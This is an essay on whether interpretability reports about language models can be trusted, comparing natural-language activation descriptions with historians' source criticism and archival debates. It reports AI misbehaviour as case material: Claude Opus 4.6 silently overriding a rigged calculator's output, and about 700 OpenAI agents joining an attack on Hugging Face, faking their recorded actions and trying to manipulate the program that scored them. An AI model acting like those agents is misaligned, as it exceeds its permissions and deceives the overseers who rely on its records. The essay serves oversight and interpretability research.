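Chalmers thinks the problem of categories is manageable because researchers can refine terms such as "belief" or replace them with more precise ones. He also doubts that anyone could explain AI systems well without some notion of goals and models of the world. Researchers can also test whether a category fits. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "soccer" direction in a model's activations with one for rugby, the model named rugby as its sport. The word "soccer" came from human language, but it let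 the researchers correctly predict what that part of the activation would do.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

"Every report is an interpretation" can mean two things. The weak thesis is that every report involves choosing what to mention and how to word it. The strong thesis is that no report is true independently of its interpreter, so a claim about a computation could be true for one reader and false for another, even if both understood it the same way.

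The weak thesis is hard to deny, and archivists have long debated a similar point about their own records. Even a log of tokens exists because somebody decided to record tokens and not something else. But it doesn't follow that the strong thesis is true. Denamganaï's formal description of truth helps to show why. Let R be the set of all pairs (h, c) in which the account c is true of the activation h. The accounts that are true of one activation are then

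A(h) = { c : (h, c) ∈ R }

The set A(h) normally has many members. "The prompt mentions a city" and "The prompt asks for a capital" are both true of the Dallas prompt, and reporting only the first doesn't make the second false. The weak thesis is about which account a writer chooses. The strong thesis follows only if that choice also changes R, the facts about which accounts are true. A writer who chooses an account outside A(h) has written a false report.

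Denamganaï avoids representing the accounts as a probability distribution. A distribution might give "city" and "capital" a probability of one half each, and readers couldn't tell whether both were true or only one was true and nobody knew which. Arguments for the strong thesis often depend on the same confusion between descriptions that can both be true, such as two that differ in emphasis, and descriptions that can't, such as conflicting claims about which XOR algorithm the network uses.

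A defender of the strong thesis could reply, following Quine, that R depends on what the words mean, and that nothing fixes their meaning completely. Davidson accepted that several interpretations of a speaker may be equally good, but he didn't think this made the facts depend on the interpreter. He compared interpretation to measuring temperature, where only what stays the same on every acceptable scale matters.

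The comparison also applies to reports about models. People may disagree about whether an internal state "represents Texas" or "encodes the state that contains Dallas", but replacing it with the corresponding internal state for California leads the model to answer "Sacramento". The small network computes XOR under all 45,702 explanations. The explanations differ on which neuron acts as which logic gate, so a report that assigns gates to neurons goes beyond what those tests can support.

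The strong thesis is more plausible for claims such as "the model believes it is being tested", because people disagree about what would count as a belief in a language model. Two readers could accept every experimental result and still disagree about whether the claim is true. But if they first agree on what the claim predicts, for example that the model will behave differently once cues suggesting a test are removed, they can check the prediction and get the same result.

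## The case for testing reports as historians test sources

Historians depend on documents that somebody selected and worded, often for a purpose. They can still learn about the past from these documents by using source criticism, a set of methods for establishing where a document comes from and which of its statements a reader can believe. Proponents of the third position apply these methods to reports of a model's computation. They accept that every report depends partly on its writer's choices, and they ask how those choices affected each statement.

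*Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1904; first published in French in 1898) gives one example of too much trust and one of too much doubt. The French mathematician Michel Chasles accepted forged letters signed by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene as real. The scholar Père Hardouin decided that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace. Langlois and Seignobos considered Hardouin just as ridiculous as Chasles.

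Historians' main rule is to judge each statement in a document separately. Each statement comes from a separate act of observing, remembering and writing, so one can be wrong while the next is right. The rule guards against readers' habit of sorting authors into good and bad, then believing everything a good author wrote. In the record of a sale, for example, a historian checks the date, place, seller, buyer, object and price separately.

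The NLA description of the rabbit couplet also needs checking claim by claim. It mentions a rabbit, which the model did go on to write about, but it includes an invented line about a white jacket.

### Where a document comes from

Historians start with external criticism, asking who wrote a document, when and where, what sources the writer used, and whether anyone has changed the text since.

Copying is a concern because it can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose 20 manuscripts of a lost text survive, and 18 have one version of a phrase while two have another. If scribes copied 17 of those 18 from the remaining one, the first version has only one independent witness, even though a majority vote would favour it. Likewise, if three chroniclers describe the same event and two of them copied the third, the three accounts count as one. Langlois and Seignobos detect copying through shared mistakes,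 since people who work independently are unlikely to make the same errors in the same places.

Probability theory explains the rule. Let A and B be two reports that support a statement S. Their combined weight is

P(A, B | S) / P(A, B | not S) = [P(A | S) / P(A | not S)] × [P(B | A, S) / P(B | A, not S)]

If reports A and B are each four times as likely when S is true as when it is false, and the two are independent, then together they are 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely when S is true. If the writer of B just copied A, then once A was written, B would be the same whether or not S were true. The second factor is then 1, and the two reports together are no stronger evidence for S than A alone.

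By the same rule, a summary of a chain of thought adds no evidence for anyone who has the full text. If five news sites repeat a developer's announcement about what its model was thinking, the developer is still the only source.

Borrowed language can mislead too. Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, took some passages from the Roman writer Suetonius, so those passages are no evidence about the ninth century. Medieval clerks copied pious phrases from standard collections into official letters, and some later scholars mistook them for signs of a prince's piety. A verbalizer's warm-start summaries are a similar source of stock phrases. Claude wrote them under instructions that suggested words such as "often" and "typically" wherever a model would be uncertain. The verbalizer may simply repeat "typically" from its training, so the word is weak evidence that the target model was uncertain.

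Historians call a document authentic if its origin is certain, but its contents may still be false. Similarly, a developer could prove that a description came from a particular activation even if every sentence in it were false.

### What the writer meant and could have known

Internal criticism examines a source's contents, beginning with what the words meant to their author. *Suffragium* meant a vote in classical Latin but could mean help in medieval Latin. To find out what an author meant by a word, historians collect the passages where that author uses it.

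Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a similar problem when they counted how often NLA descriptions showed Claude Opus 4.6 suspecting a test. Some descriptions referred directly to a safety evaluation, while others only noted that the text looked like a chemistry exam. They instructed an automated grader to count only the first kind, and it agreed with their judgments on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. They also ran the NLA on 50 ordinary coding sessions. The grader flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Even a direct mention of an evaluation can therefore reflect the topic of the conversation rather than a suspicion of being tested.

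The historian then asks whether the author had a reason to lie and was in a position to know. Langlois and Seignobos list common causes of false statements, several of which have close parallels in reports about models:

- Filling in a form. People who have to complete a form often invent details. The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five snippets, however little the activation contains.
- Answering a question. A question suggests its own answer, or at least the form of the answer. The activation oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained scored up to 10 per cent higher or lower when they reworded the questions slightly.
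- A poor view of events. A junior official can't reliably describe a secret meeting of ministers. A verbalizer that receives one activation likewise has no direct view of what happened at other positions.

Langlois and Seignobos also warn that vivid detail and a sincere tone are no proof of accuracy, since a practised liar can supply both.

### Remains and accounts

The nineteenth-century German historian Johann Gustav Droysen distinguished the remains of past events from accounts that people wrote to inform others. For example, a merchant's bill is part of what remains of a sale, while a chronicler's story about the sale is an account of it. Ernst Bernheim drew a similar distinction in his 1889 textbook on historical method.

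Marc Bloch, a French medievalist who wrote *The Historian's Craft* during the Second World War, preferred evidence that nobody had intended for historians. The Egyptians, for example, put guides to the afterlife in tombs for the dead to use, and historians can use those guides to learn what the Egyptians believed. Bloch knew that such evidence could also be wrong or forged, but the people who wrote it at least weren't trying to shape what later readers thought of them.

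An activation is part of the remains of a computation, while an NLA description is an account that another model wrote afterwards. A chain of thought can contain both. In the divisor problem, the remainder of 147 that Claude wrote down was part of the calculation, but a sentence explaining why it chose its method would be an account.

The classification also depends on what the reader wants to know. A false NLA description is a bad account of the target model, but the verbalizer's own computation produced it, so someone studying how the warm start affects a verbalizer could learn from it.

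Bloch's preference suggests a reason not to train models on how their reasoning looks to a monitor. Such training would make the reasoning partly an account written for the monitor.

### The rigged calculator

Automated tests in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, a rigged calculation tool returned 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without comment. The system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons but also instructed the model to report results accurately.

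The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer worked out in advance. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

External criticism starts with who wrote this account. The verbalizer, a copy of Opus 4.6 first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, wrote each description from a single activation. The researchers then read many of these descriptions and used them to write a story about a calculation in advance. They also withheld the exact wording of the system prompt, which other readers would need to judge how far it encouraged the model to keep quiet about the tool.

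The story contains at least four claims. To check it, the researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how strongly features inside the model influenced a particular output.

| Claim | Where the evidence would be | What the attribution graph adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model had worked out 491 before the tool ran. | An activation from before the tool's reply | Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. |
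| It relied on that number instead of the tool's result. | The links between earlier states and the answer | Both numbers influenced the answer, 491 more strongly. |
| It registered the discrepancy. | The activation where it gave the answer | Nothing directly |
| It had not planned to deceive. | Activations from before the answer | Nothing directly |

A single activation could be enough to support the first claim. But the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can presumably do the same arithmetic. If the activation contained only the problem, the verbalizer might have worked out the answer itself and reported it as something the target had already computed.

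The second claim is about how states at different positions affected each other, so no single activation can establish it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA shows what an activation contains at one point and can't show what algorithm the model runs. This part of the story also needs correcting, because the graph shows that the tool's result did have some influence on the answer.

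How often a statement recurs matters for the third claim. The researchers give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several positions, and they tested the reliability of this rule separately. But the same verbalizer writes all the descriptions, and activations at neighbouring positions share much of their content. Repetition can help rule out a random error in one description, but not a tendency the verbalizer learned in training, so ten mentions are weaker evidence than ten independent witnesses would be. The references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so they lack even this support.

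The fourth claim relies on silence, since the descriptions of earlier activations didn't mention deception. Langlois and Seignobos sometimes use silence as evidence, as when they date a document partly by the first event it leaves out, provided the author would have mentioned the event if he had known of it. It's hard to show that an NLA meets this condition. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet NLA descriptions of the activations next to those words didn't mention the suspicion. If an NLA can miss something the model is writing at that moment, its silence about a plan to deceive is weak evidence that there was no plan.

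How much the graph adds depends on whether it is an independent source. It doesn't use the verbalizer, the reconstructor or Claude's summaries. But the researchers already knew the NLA's account when they made the graph, so they knew which pattern to look for. Someone also had to decide what each feature meant. And the graph estimates influence from gradients, which measure how much an output would respond to a small change, so it is weaker evidence than changing the feature and running the model again.

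A historian would ask whether the two methods share mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong general agreement between NLA descriptions and features, but agreement can come from both being right or from both having the same bias. The most worrying explanation for the NLA's first claim, that the model did the calculation in advance, is that the verbalizer did the arithmetic itself. That couldn't have made an "ends with 91" feature active in the target model, so the graph rules this explanation out and the claim is well supported. The evidence that the model registered the discrepancy is much weaker.

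The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood would have objected to stopping there. In *The Idea of History* (1946), he criticised what he called scissors-and-paste history, in which historians collect statements from their sources, discard the doubtful ones and combine the rest. He thought historians should start from a question and treat every statement, true or false, as evidence. In a detective story he invented to explain this, a rector's daughter falsely confesses to a murder, and the inspector asks why she is lying.

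The calculator case supports his objection. Even if all four claims were true, they wouldn't explain why the model failed to mention the tool's result. The model might have treated the result as an obvious error not worth mentioning, or it might have left the result out because of the instruction about hidden outputs. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove that instruction and run the conversation again. They could also investigate why the verbalizer wrote about deception at that token, which would be worth knowing even if the model had not deceived anyone.

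### The motives of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why the agents had joined. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chains of thought.

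The investigators first checked their records by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. They also found that agents had faked some of their recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. When they quote an agent's reasoning, they mark which passages are raw text and which are paraphrases. Editors of old manuscripts similarly separate what a manuscript contains from their own reconstructions.

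The messages were accounts written for other agents, sometimes to persuade them. One agent urged another to go through with an experiment that would ruin its own task, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. That message is poor evidence of how useful the result would have been. The chains of thought are closer to the unintended evidence that Bloch preferred. Agents worked hard to fake their recorded actions but didn't seem interested in faking their reasoning, where many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

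The evidence about motives is less direct. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their apparent reasons for joining. It labeled 97 as seeking information about, or access to, the program that would score their work, 89 as seeking task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could receive more than one label. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

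A historian would be wary of this analyst. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the analyst, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The figure of 97 is one model's interpretation of what the agents wrote about their reasons, and those accounts may have been unfaithful.

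The agents' actions also support the general claim that they cared about how the scoring program worked. The investigators estimate that, in the day or so before the attack, most activity on the message board went into projects meant to make the scoring program treat cheating as legitimate. This evidence can't confirm the exact figure or show what any single agent wanted.

### Where the comparison with historians fails

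Historians can't rerun the events their sources describe, but researchers with access to a model can run the same conversation again, save every activation, and change one thing at a time. For example, they could make the rigged tool return 493, or replace it with one that gives the right answer and see whether the references to deception disappear. They can also have the verbalizer describe the same activation many times.

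People without that access are in much the same position as historians. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. A member of the public who reads an NLA description of Claude Opus 4.6 can't rerun the model with one activation changed.

Many of Langlois and Seignobos's questions are about an author's motives, such as interests, loyalties and vanity. A verbalizer has no motives of its own, but its training objective creates biases that a historian wouldn't expect in a human witness. The verbalizer may keep a false detail if it helps the reconstructor, and leave out an important fact if it doesn't. But the objective doesn't reward protecting the target model's reputation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA might report honestly on a model that would lie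 about itself.

The historian's questions also rely on long experience of how people lie and make mistakes. Langlois and Seignobos drew up their list from what they called "the habits of normal humanity", and nobody has comparable experience with verbalizers. A description in the style of a careful human analyst can make readers expect the errors such an analyst would make. But researchers can gain this experience much faster than historians did, by running a verbalizer on thousands of texts whose contents they already know and counting its mistakes.

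## Whether any record is neutral

Archivists debated whether records can be neutral long before anyone tried to read a language model's activations. Hilary Jenkinson, who later headed Britain's Public Record Office, gave the classic defence of neutrality in his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). He held that archives are impartial because the people who made them were conducting their affairs, not writing for later readers. *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (2016) sets out his reasoning. Routine business produces records as a by-product, and since a routine transaction has no aim beyond its own completion, neither do the records it leaves behind.

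Jenkinson called a record "impartial" if it was not made for later readers, whether or not it was trustworthy. A ledger in which a clerk entered a false payment to hide a theft is still impartial in this sense, because the clerk was trying to deceive his employer, not a future historian. Activations are impartial too, but an NLA description is not, because it is produced for later readers.

Jenkinson also thought that records depend on one another. An office records one decision across letters, minutes and accounts, and a single letter may mean little without the rest. He therefore wanted archivists to keep everything they received, apart from exact duplicates. An archivist who keeps only what future historians might want makes their choices for them and breaks the links between documents.

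But governments were producing far more paper than archives could manage, and Jenkinson admitted that he couldn't reconcile choosing which records to keep with being impartial. He preferred to let the offices that had created the papers decide which to destroy. The American archivist F. Gerald Ham later objected that this ignored the problem. Another American, T. R. Schellenberg, made usefulness to researchers a reason for keeping a record.

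### Reliability and authenticity

An impartial record can be false, so archivists need other grounds for trusting it. Duranti's 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity* separates two qualities that people often confuse. A record is reliable if its users can treat it as the fact it stands for. For example, an official who sees a reliable certificate of citizenship can treat the holder as a citizen. A record is authentic if it is the document it is presented as and nobody has altered or replaced it.

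According to Duranti, a record's reliability depends on whether it has all the elements its type requires, such as a date and a signature, and on how strictly rules controlled its creation. She compares a memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office with one that the manager emails straight to an employee. Both are originals, but the employee can act on the first and should verify the second. An electronic time stamp would help show that the email was authentic, but it wouldn't make the email more reliable. A copy can even be more reliable than its original. Roman officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and this procedure gave the copies a standing that the private documents lacked.

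NLA descriptions do well on Duranti's standard for procedure, since the verbalizer always works from the same prompt. But Duranti also wants the writer of a record to be competent to make it and to have a duty or a direct interest in making it accurate. Training rewards the verbalizer for reconstruction rather than for accuracy.

Duranti adds that users can presume a record is true if it is both reliable and authentic, a presumption she says literate societies generally accept. It is justified only to the extent that evidence shows the procedure produces accurate records.

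### Purpose and power

Many archivists have since rejected the idea that records are impartial by-products. *What is Recorded is Never Simply ‘What Happened’* (Trace, 2002) describes a newer view in which people construct and maintain records for social purposes. An arrest report, for instance, is a by-product of police work, but the officer writes it knowing that a lawyer may later look for gaps in it.

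In *Archives, Records, and Power*, Schwartz and Cook (2002) argue that powerful people and institutions set up archives to protect their own position, and that archivists help decide whose past survives. In their view, archives are therefore not the passive resources they are commonly taken to be. A collection could misrepresent the past even if every document in it were accurate.

Historians have found bias in dry administrative documents too. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, cite work showing that these documents can reflect what an institution wanted to show and preserve. Scanning and transcription then remove further evidence, such as a change of ink or handwriting. The European Parliament's archive has invited the public to "chat directly" with its documents, so Finn and Khosrowi worry about AI assistants that answer questions from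 digitised archives. Users receive another interpretation, which a language model has written from the documents that somebody chose to digitise.

But Finn and Khosrowi also accept that some basic information in sources, such as a date or a list of who attended a meeting, is less prone to this kind of distortion. Suppose the minutes of a meeting name six directors but omit the secretary who took the minutes, because nobody thought she counted as present. The omission reflects the institution's view of her, but the six names can still be correct. Trace, and Schwartz and Cook, give good reasons to ask who made a record and what is missing from it, but those reasons don't make its individual entries false.

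### The verbatim transcript

If any written report of a complicated event is neutral, a court transcript should be. The court reporter must take down every word and may not summarise, so they seem to have very little choice about what to write.

The linguist Elinor Ochs, who studied young children's speech, argued in *Transcription as Theory* (1979) that even transcribing a recording requires theoretical decisions. A transcript that included every sound, glance and movement would be too dense to use, so the transcriber has to decide what matters. Layout also affects how people read a transcript. Researchers usually print a conversation like a play script, with each turn below the previous one, which encourages readers to treat each remark as a reply to the one above it. Adults often do reply this way, but a small child may be continuing their own earlier remark or responding to a toy. Ochs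 considered putting each speaker in a separate column, but people who read from left to right tend to see the speaker on the left as leading the conversation.

In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Taylor Jones, Jessica Kalbfeld and colleagues investigated a different fault. They played recordings of everyday sentences in African American English to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia and asked them to transcribe and paraphrase what they heard. The profession requires reporters to show at least 95 per cent accuracy. They transcribed 59.5 per cent of the sentences entirely correctly and got 82.9 per cent of individual words right, which is closer to how the profession measures accuracy. Only about a third of their paraphrases were accurate, and about 31 per cent of the transcriptions changed who did what, when or where. One reporter turned "He don't be in that neighborhood", which means that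 he isn't usually there, into "We going to be in this neighborhood".

These reporters met most of Duranti's conditions, since they had professional training, a set procedure and a duty to be accurate, but their certification tests hadn't measured how well they understood this dialect. A strict procedure can still produce false records of material it hasn't been tested on. Similarly, a verbalizer that has done well on ordinary web text could produce false records of activations from a safety test.

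The two studies also show why "not neutral" is too broad a criticism. Ochs's transcribers chose what to include and how to lay it out, so two of them could produce very different but correct transcripts. The reporter who wrote "We going to be" made a mistake that no change of layout or emphasis would fix.

### Layer, token and question

People who produce reports on a language model choose where to look and what to ask. Some of these choices have had measurable effects.

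The choice of layer affected the hidden-objective audit. Before giving the NLA to an auditor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe. They read the activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. When the NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, its descriptions increasingly used terms connected with reward-model bias as training went on, and sometimes named the invented Oxford study. The increase was uneven, with a spike about halfway through training that the researchers couldn't explain. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named individual biases but never used these terms.

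The difference is probably in the model and not just in the NLAs, because earlier work with features also failed to find reward-model bias at later layers. But an auditor with only the later-layer NLA would have read about chocolate in recipes and seen nothing connecting it to the other oddities.

The choice of tokens affected measurements of whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 tokens at random from the model's replies. They counted the model as aware if the description of at least one token referred to an evaluation. In the blackmail test, they found awareness in fewer transcripts with this method than from the model's own words.

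A simple calculation shows how easily that can happen. If a share p of the tokens would reveal the suspicion and the researchers sample n of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the suspicion shows up at 20 tokens in a reply of 4,000. A sample of 50 tokens would find it only 22 per cent of the time, and a sample of 200 would find it 63 per cent of the time. Larger samples also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5 per cent of transcripts without any awareness would count as aware with 50 tokens, and about 18 per cent with 200. The percentage of "aware" transcripts therefore depends partly on the sample size the researchers chose, and they call their any-of-50 rule arbitrary. Sampling can't fully explain the blackmail result, though, because descriptions of tokens right next to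 the stated suspicion didn't mention it either.

Reading every token would remove the need to sample, but it takes a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of description for one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. The researchers face the same difficulty as Jenkinson's archivists, who had more material than they could keep and no neutral way to reduce it.

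The wording of the question also matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions they put to activation oracles, the oracles' scores moved by about 10 per cent. In one test, they asked either "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or whether the assistant had answered this way out of ethical concern. The second question supplies a motive, so the oracle can just answer yes.

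Open questions don't always get sensible answers. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. Some oracles, first trained on two or three million examples of reproducing the text before an activation, kept doing that in one test instead of answering the question. The researchers think they probably made such problems worse by training their oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so the 10 per cent figure may not apply to better oracles.

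These effects do not all count equally against the idea of a faithful record. Activations from two layers or two tokens are different internal states, so different descriptions of them can both be true. Only variation caused by rewording the question is direct evidence that the report depends on something other than the state it describes, because rewording leaves the activation unchanged. If an oracle's answer to one wording is that the assistant acted out of ethical concern, and its answer to another is that it didn't, at least one of the answers is wrong.

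### A complete dump of activations

A laboratory could try to avoid these choices by saving every activation from a run, at every layer and position. No one would have to pick a layer, sample tokens or word a question, and the links between the states would survive. This would be about as close as anyone could get to Jenkinson's ideal archive.

A record of a model's activations still wouldn't be neutral in every respect, because somebody would have decided which conversations to save. Schwartz and Cook's objection applies to a laboratory that keeps the activations from its successful safety tests and deletes the rest.

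A dump would be of little use without the model's weights, and its readers would also need to know the settings of the run. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the system prompt said that the model would earn a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. But the result depended on small details of the prompt and on how the computer carried out the arithmetic, and it didn't seem to appear at all through the public version of the model. A complete dump from that experiment would be accurate, but someone who didn't know the settings could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model that customers use. Like the settings, Duranti's date and signature on paper records connect the content with the circumstances in which someone produced it.

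Above all, a dump of activations contains no claims such as "the model expected a test", so the reader has to do all the interpretation before using it to answer an auditor's question. Sparse autoencoders come closer to a complete description that people can read. Anthropic notes that such methods can, at least in principle, break an activation down exhaustively. In practice they leave gaps that are hard to predict, and people still have to label the features.

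### What disclosure can repair

A selective report misleads when readers take it to be complete. "The NLA descriptions did not mention a safety test" may be true, but many readers would conclude that the model did not suspect one. "None of the descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens at one layer mentioned a safety test" suggests a much weaker conclusion, which the evidence supports.

Disclosure can repair this kind of misunderstanding. For an NLA description, readers would need to know the model version and settings, the layer, how the researchers chose the tokens, how many descriptions they generated, and who selected the quotations. For an activation oracle, readers would also need to know the exact question the researchers asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues label the example descriptions in their paper as curated excerpts, so readers can tell that they are not seeing a typical page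 of output.

Disclosure helps much less with false claims. A court reporter who misheard a sentence can't disclose the mistake without knowing about it. If a note said that the reporter had never trained on the speaker's dialect, readers would know to be careful, but they still wouldn't have the missing words. Readers also can't correct for the unknown biases that an NLA picks up in its warm start. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the full prompt used for the warm-start summaries, so other researchers can try a different one and see what changes.

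That suggests how to settle the dispute for a particular kind of claim. Researchers could keep one activation fixed and vary everything else, using verbalizers that learned from different models' summaries, several prompts, and oracles with differently worded questions. If a claim appeared only with one model's summaries or one wording, it could reasonably be attributed to those summaries or that wording. If it appeared with nearly all of them, people who call every report an interpretation would have to explain why such different choices led to the same claim. The three NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared in their main measurements can't provide this test, because each was for a different Claude model and all three learned from the same training data.

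Changing the layer requires more care, because the internal state changes with it. The reward-model terms disappeared at the later layer, but an accurate NLA may have had nothing to report there. A fair test would be to check whether a claim appears at the layers where another method, such as a probe, finds the same information, and is absent where that method finds none.

Court reporters who don't know a feature of a dialect could all make the same mistake, and verbalizers might too. The test would therefore need to include activations for which researchers already know the right answer, just as Jones and colleagues knew what the speakers in their recordings had said. The verbalizers' error rate on those cases would show how far their agreement can be trusted on the others.

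## Whether a high score shows that a report is true

A neuron label is scored on how well it predicts the neuron's activity, and an NLA description on how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. If a high score showed that a report was true, readers wouldn't have to check each claim. Researchers have tested this by comparing the claims in high-scoring reports with facts they could establish in other ways.

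### High-scoring labels for neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a random sample of 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all from the small minority that had scored at least 0.8. It treated each label as a prediction that the neuron would be active on everything the label covered and on nothing else.

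They tested the prediction in both directions. First, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active there. Then they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. When they checked the test sentences by hand, over 95 per cent were valid. Two standard measures summarise the results:

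precision = (test items the label covers on which the neuron is active) / (all test items the label covers)

recall = (test items the label covers on which the neuron is active) / (all test items on which the neuron is active)

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so a neuron was, on average, inactive on about a third of the items its label covered, and the label missed half of the items that activated it. For example, one neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that mentioned no day.

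The labels still contained some information. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons. But the correlation between F1 and GPT-4's original score was about −0.1, so within this group a higher score from GPT-4 didn't mean a more accurate label. GPT-4's scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score might show little correlation over such a narrow range.

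An invented example from the same paper explains how a bad label can score well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five in which the neuron was most active and five random ones. The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If a share n of all passages contain "2001", the probability of that is

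1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one passage in a thousand contains a case in which the label is wrong, the probability that the scoring passages include such a case is about 0.5 per cent, so the label would usually get a perfect score.

### How often an NLA's claims are true

The reconstruction score doesn't compare claims with the facts. To measure how often the claims were true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on general text. They had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims it could check against the text and judge each one.

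More specific claims were less likely to be true. About 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were true, such as the claim that it concerned records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. The figure was 28 per cent for claims that named a person, source or other entity, and 24 per cent for details such as alleged quotations. Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between themes and details is too large for occasional mistakes to explain.

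Researchers call the false claims confabulations, meaning fluent claims that neither the input nor the activation supports. Most were related to the text's subject. One description included the false claim that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such a mistake is hard to notice because a text on that subject could easily have mentioned the chronicle.

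Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat as FVE rose during training. It should have fallen if better reconstruction made descriptions more truthful. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), a preprint that repeated the training on three open models, reports that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved.

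Training did make the descriptions more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and the results improved as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, improved from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task. A description can therefore become more useful while the proportion of false claims stays the same. FVE also poorly predicted which NLA would do best. The one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. The target models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

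The researchers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This supports giving more weight to recurring claims about the input, but nobody has shown that the same holds for claims about what the model is thinking.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, which suggests that the reconstructor relies more on true claims. But deleting a false claim on the right subject also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, the name of the wrong king can still help the reconstructor if he belongs to the right dynasty. Both patterns were noisy within individual texts, so Fraser-Taliente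 and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. They also note that if true claims help more, one might expect further training to reduce confabulation, but they didn't see this.

### False descriptions that score almost as well

The experiment with deliberately false summaries, described earlier, tested more directly how scores relate to truth. It came from MATS, an AI safety research training programme, in the summer of 2026.

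Reinforcement learning had easily removed the fixed sentence about Carthage, so the researchers tried a harder version in which Claude used metaphors to work a love of Carthage into every summary, leaving no separate sentence to drop. After 200 iterations, only 0.6 per cent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage.

To measure false claims, the researchers took 1,000 new passages and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1. They called the claims that passed "plausible" because nobody knows what an activation encodes, but Opus 4.8 checked whether each claim was true of the passage. The table compares the results with those for the Opus 4.6 NLA.

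| Target model and warm start | Final FVE | Share of claims true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 64% for themes, 28% for entities, 24% for details |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Comparing the two Qwen rows is fairer because they share a target model, a training method and a judge. One NLA made about ten times as many true claims as the other, but their FVEs differed by only 0.02. The Opus row comes from different texts and a different judge, but it also gives no reason to expect the NLA with the highest FVE to be the most truthful.

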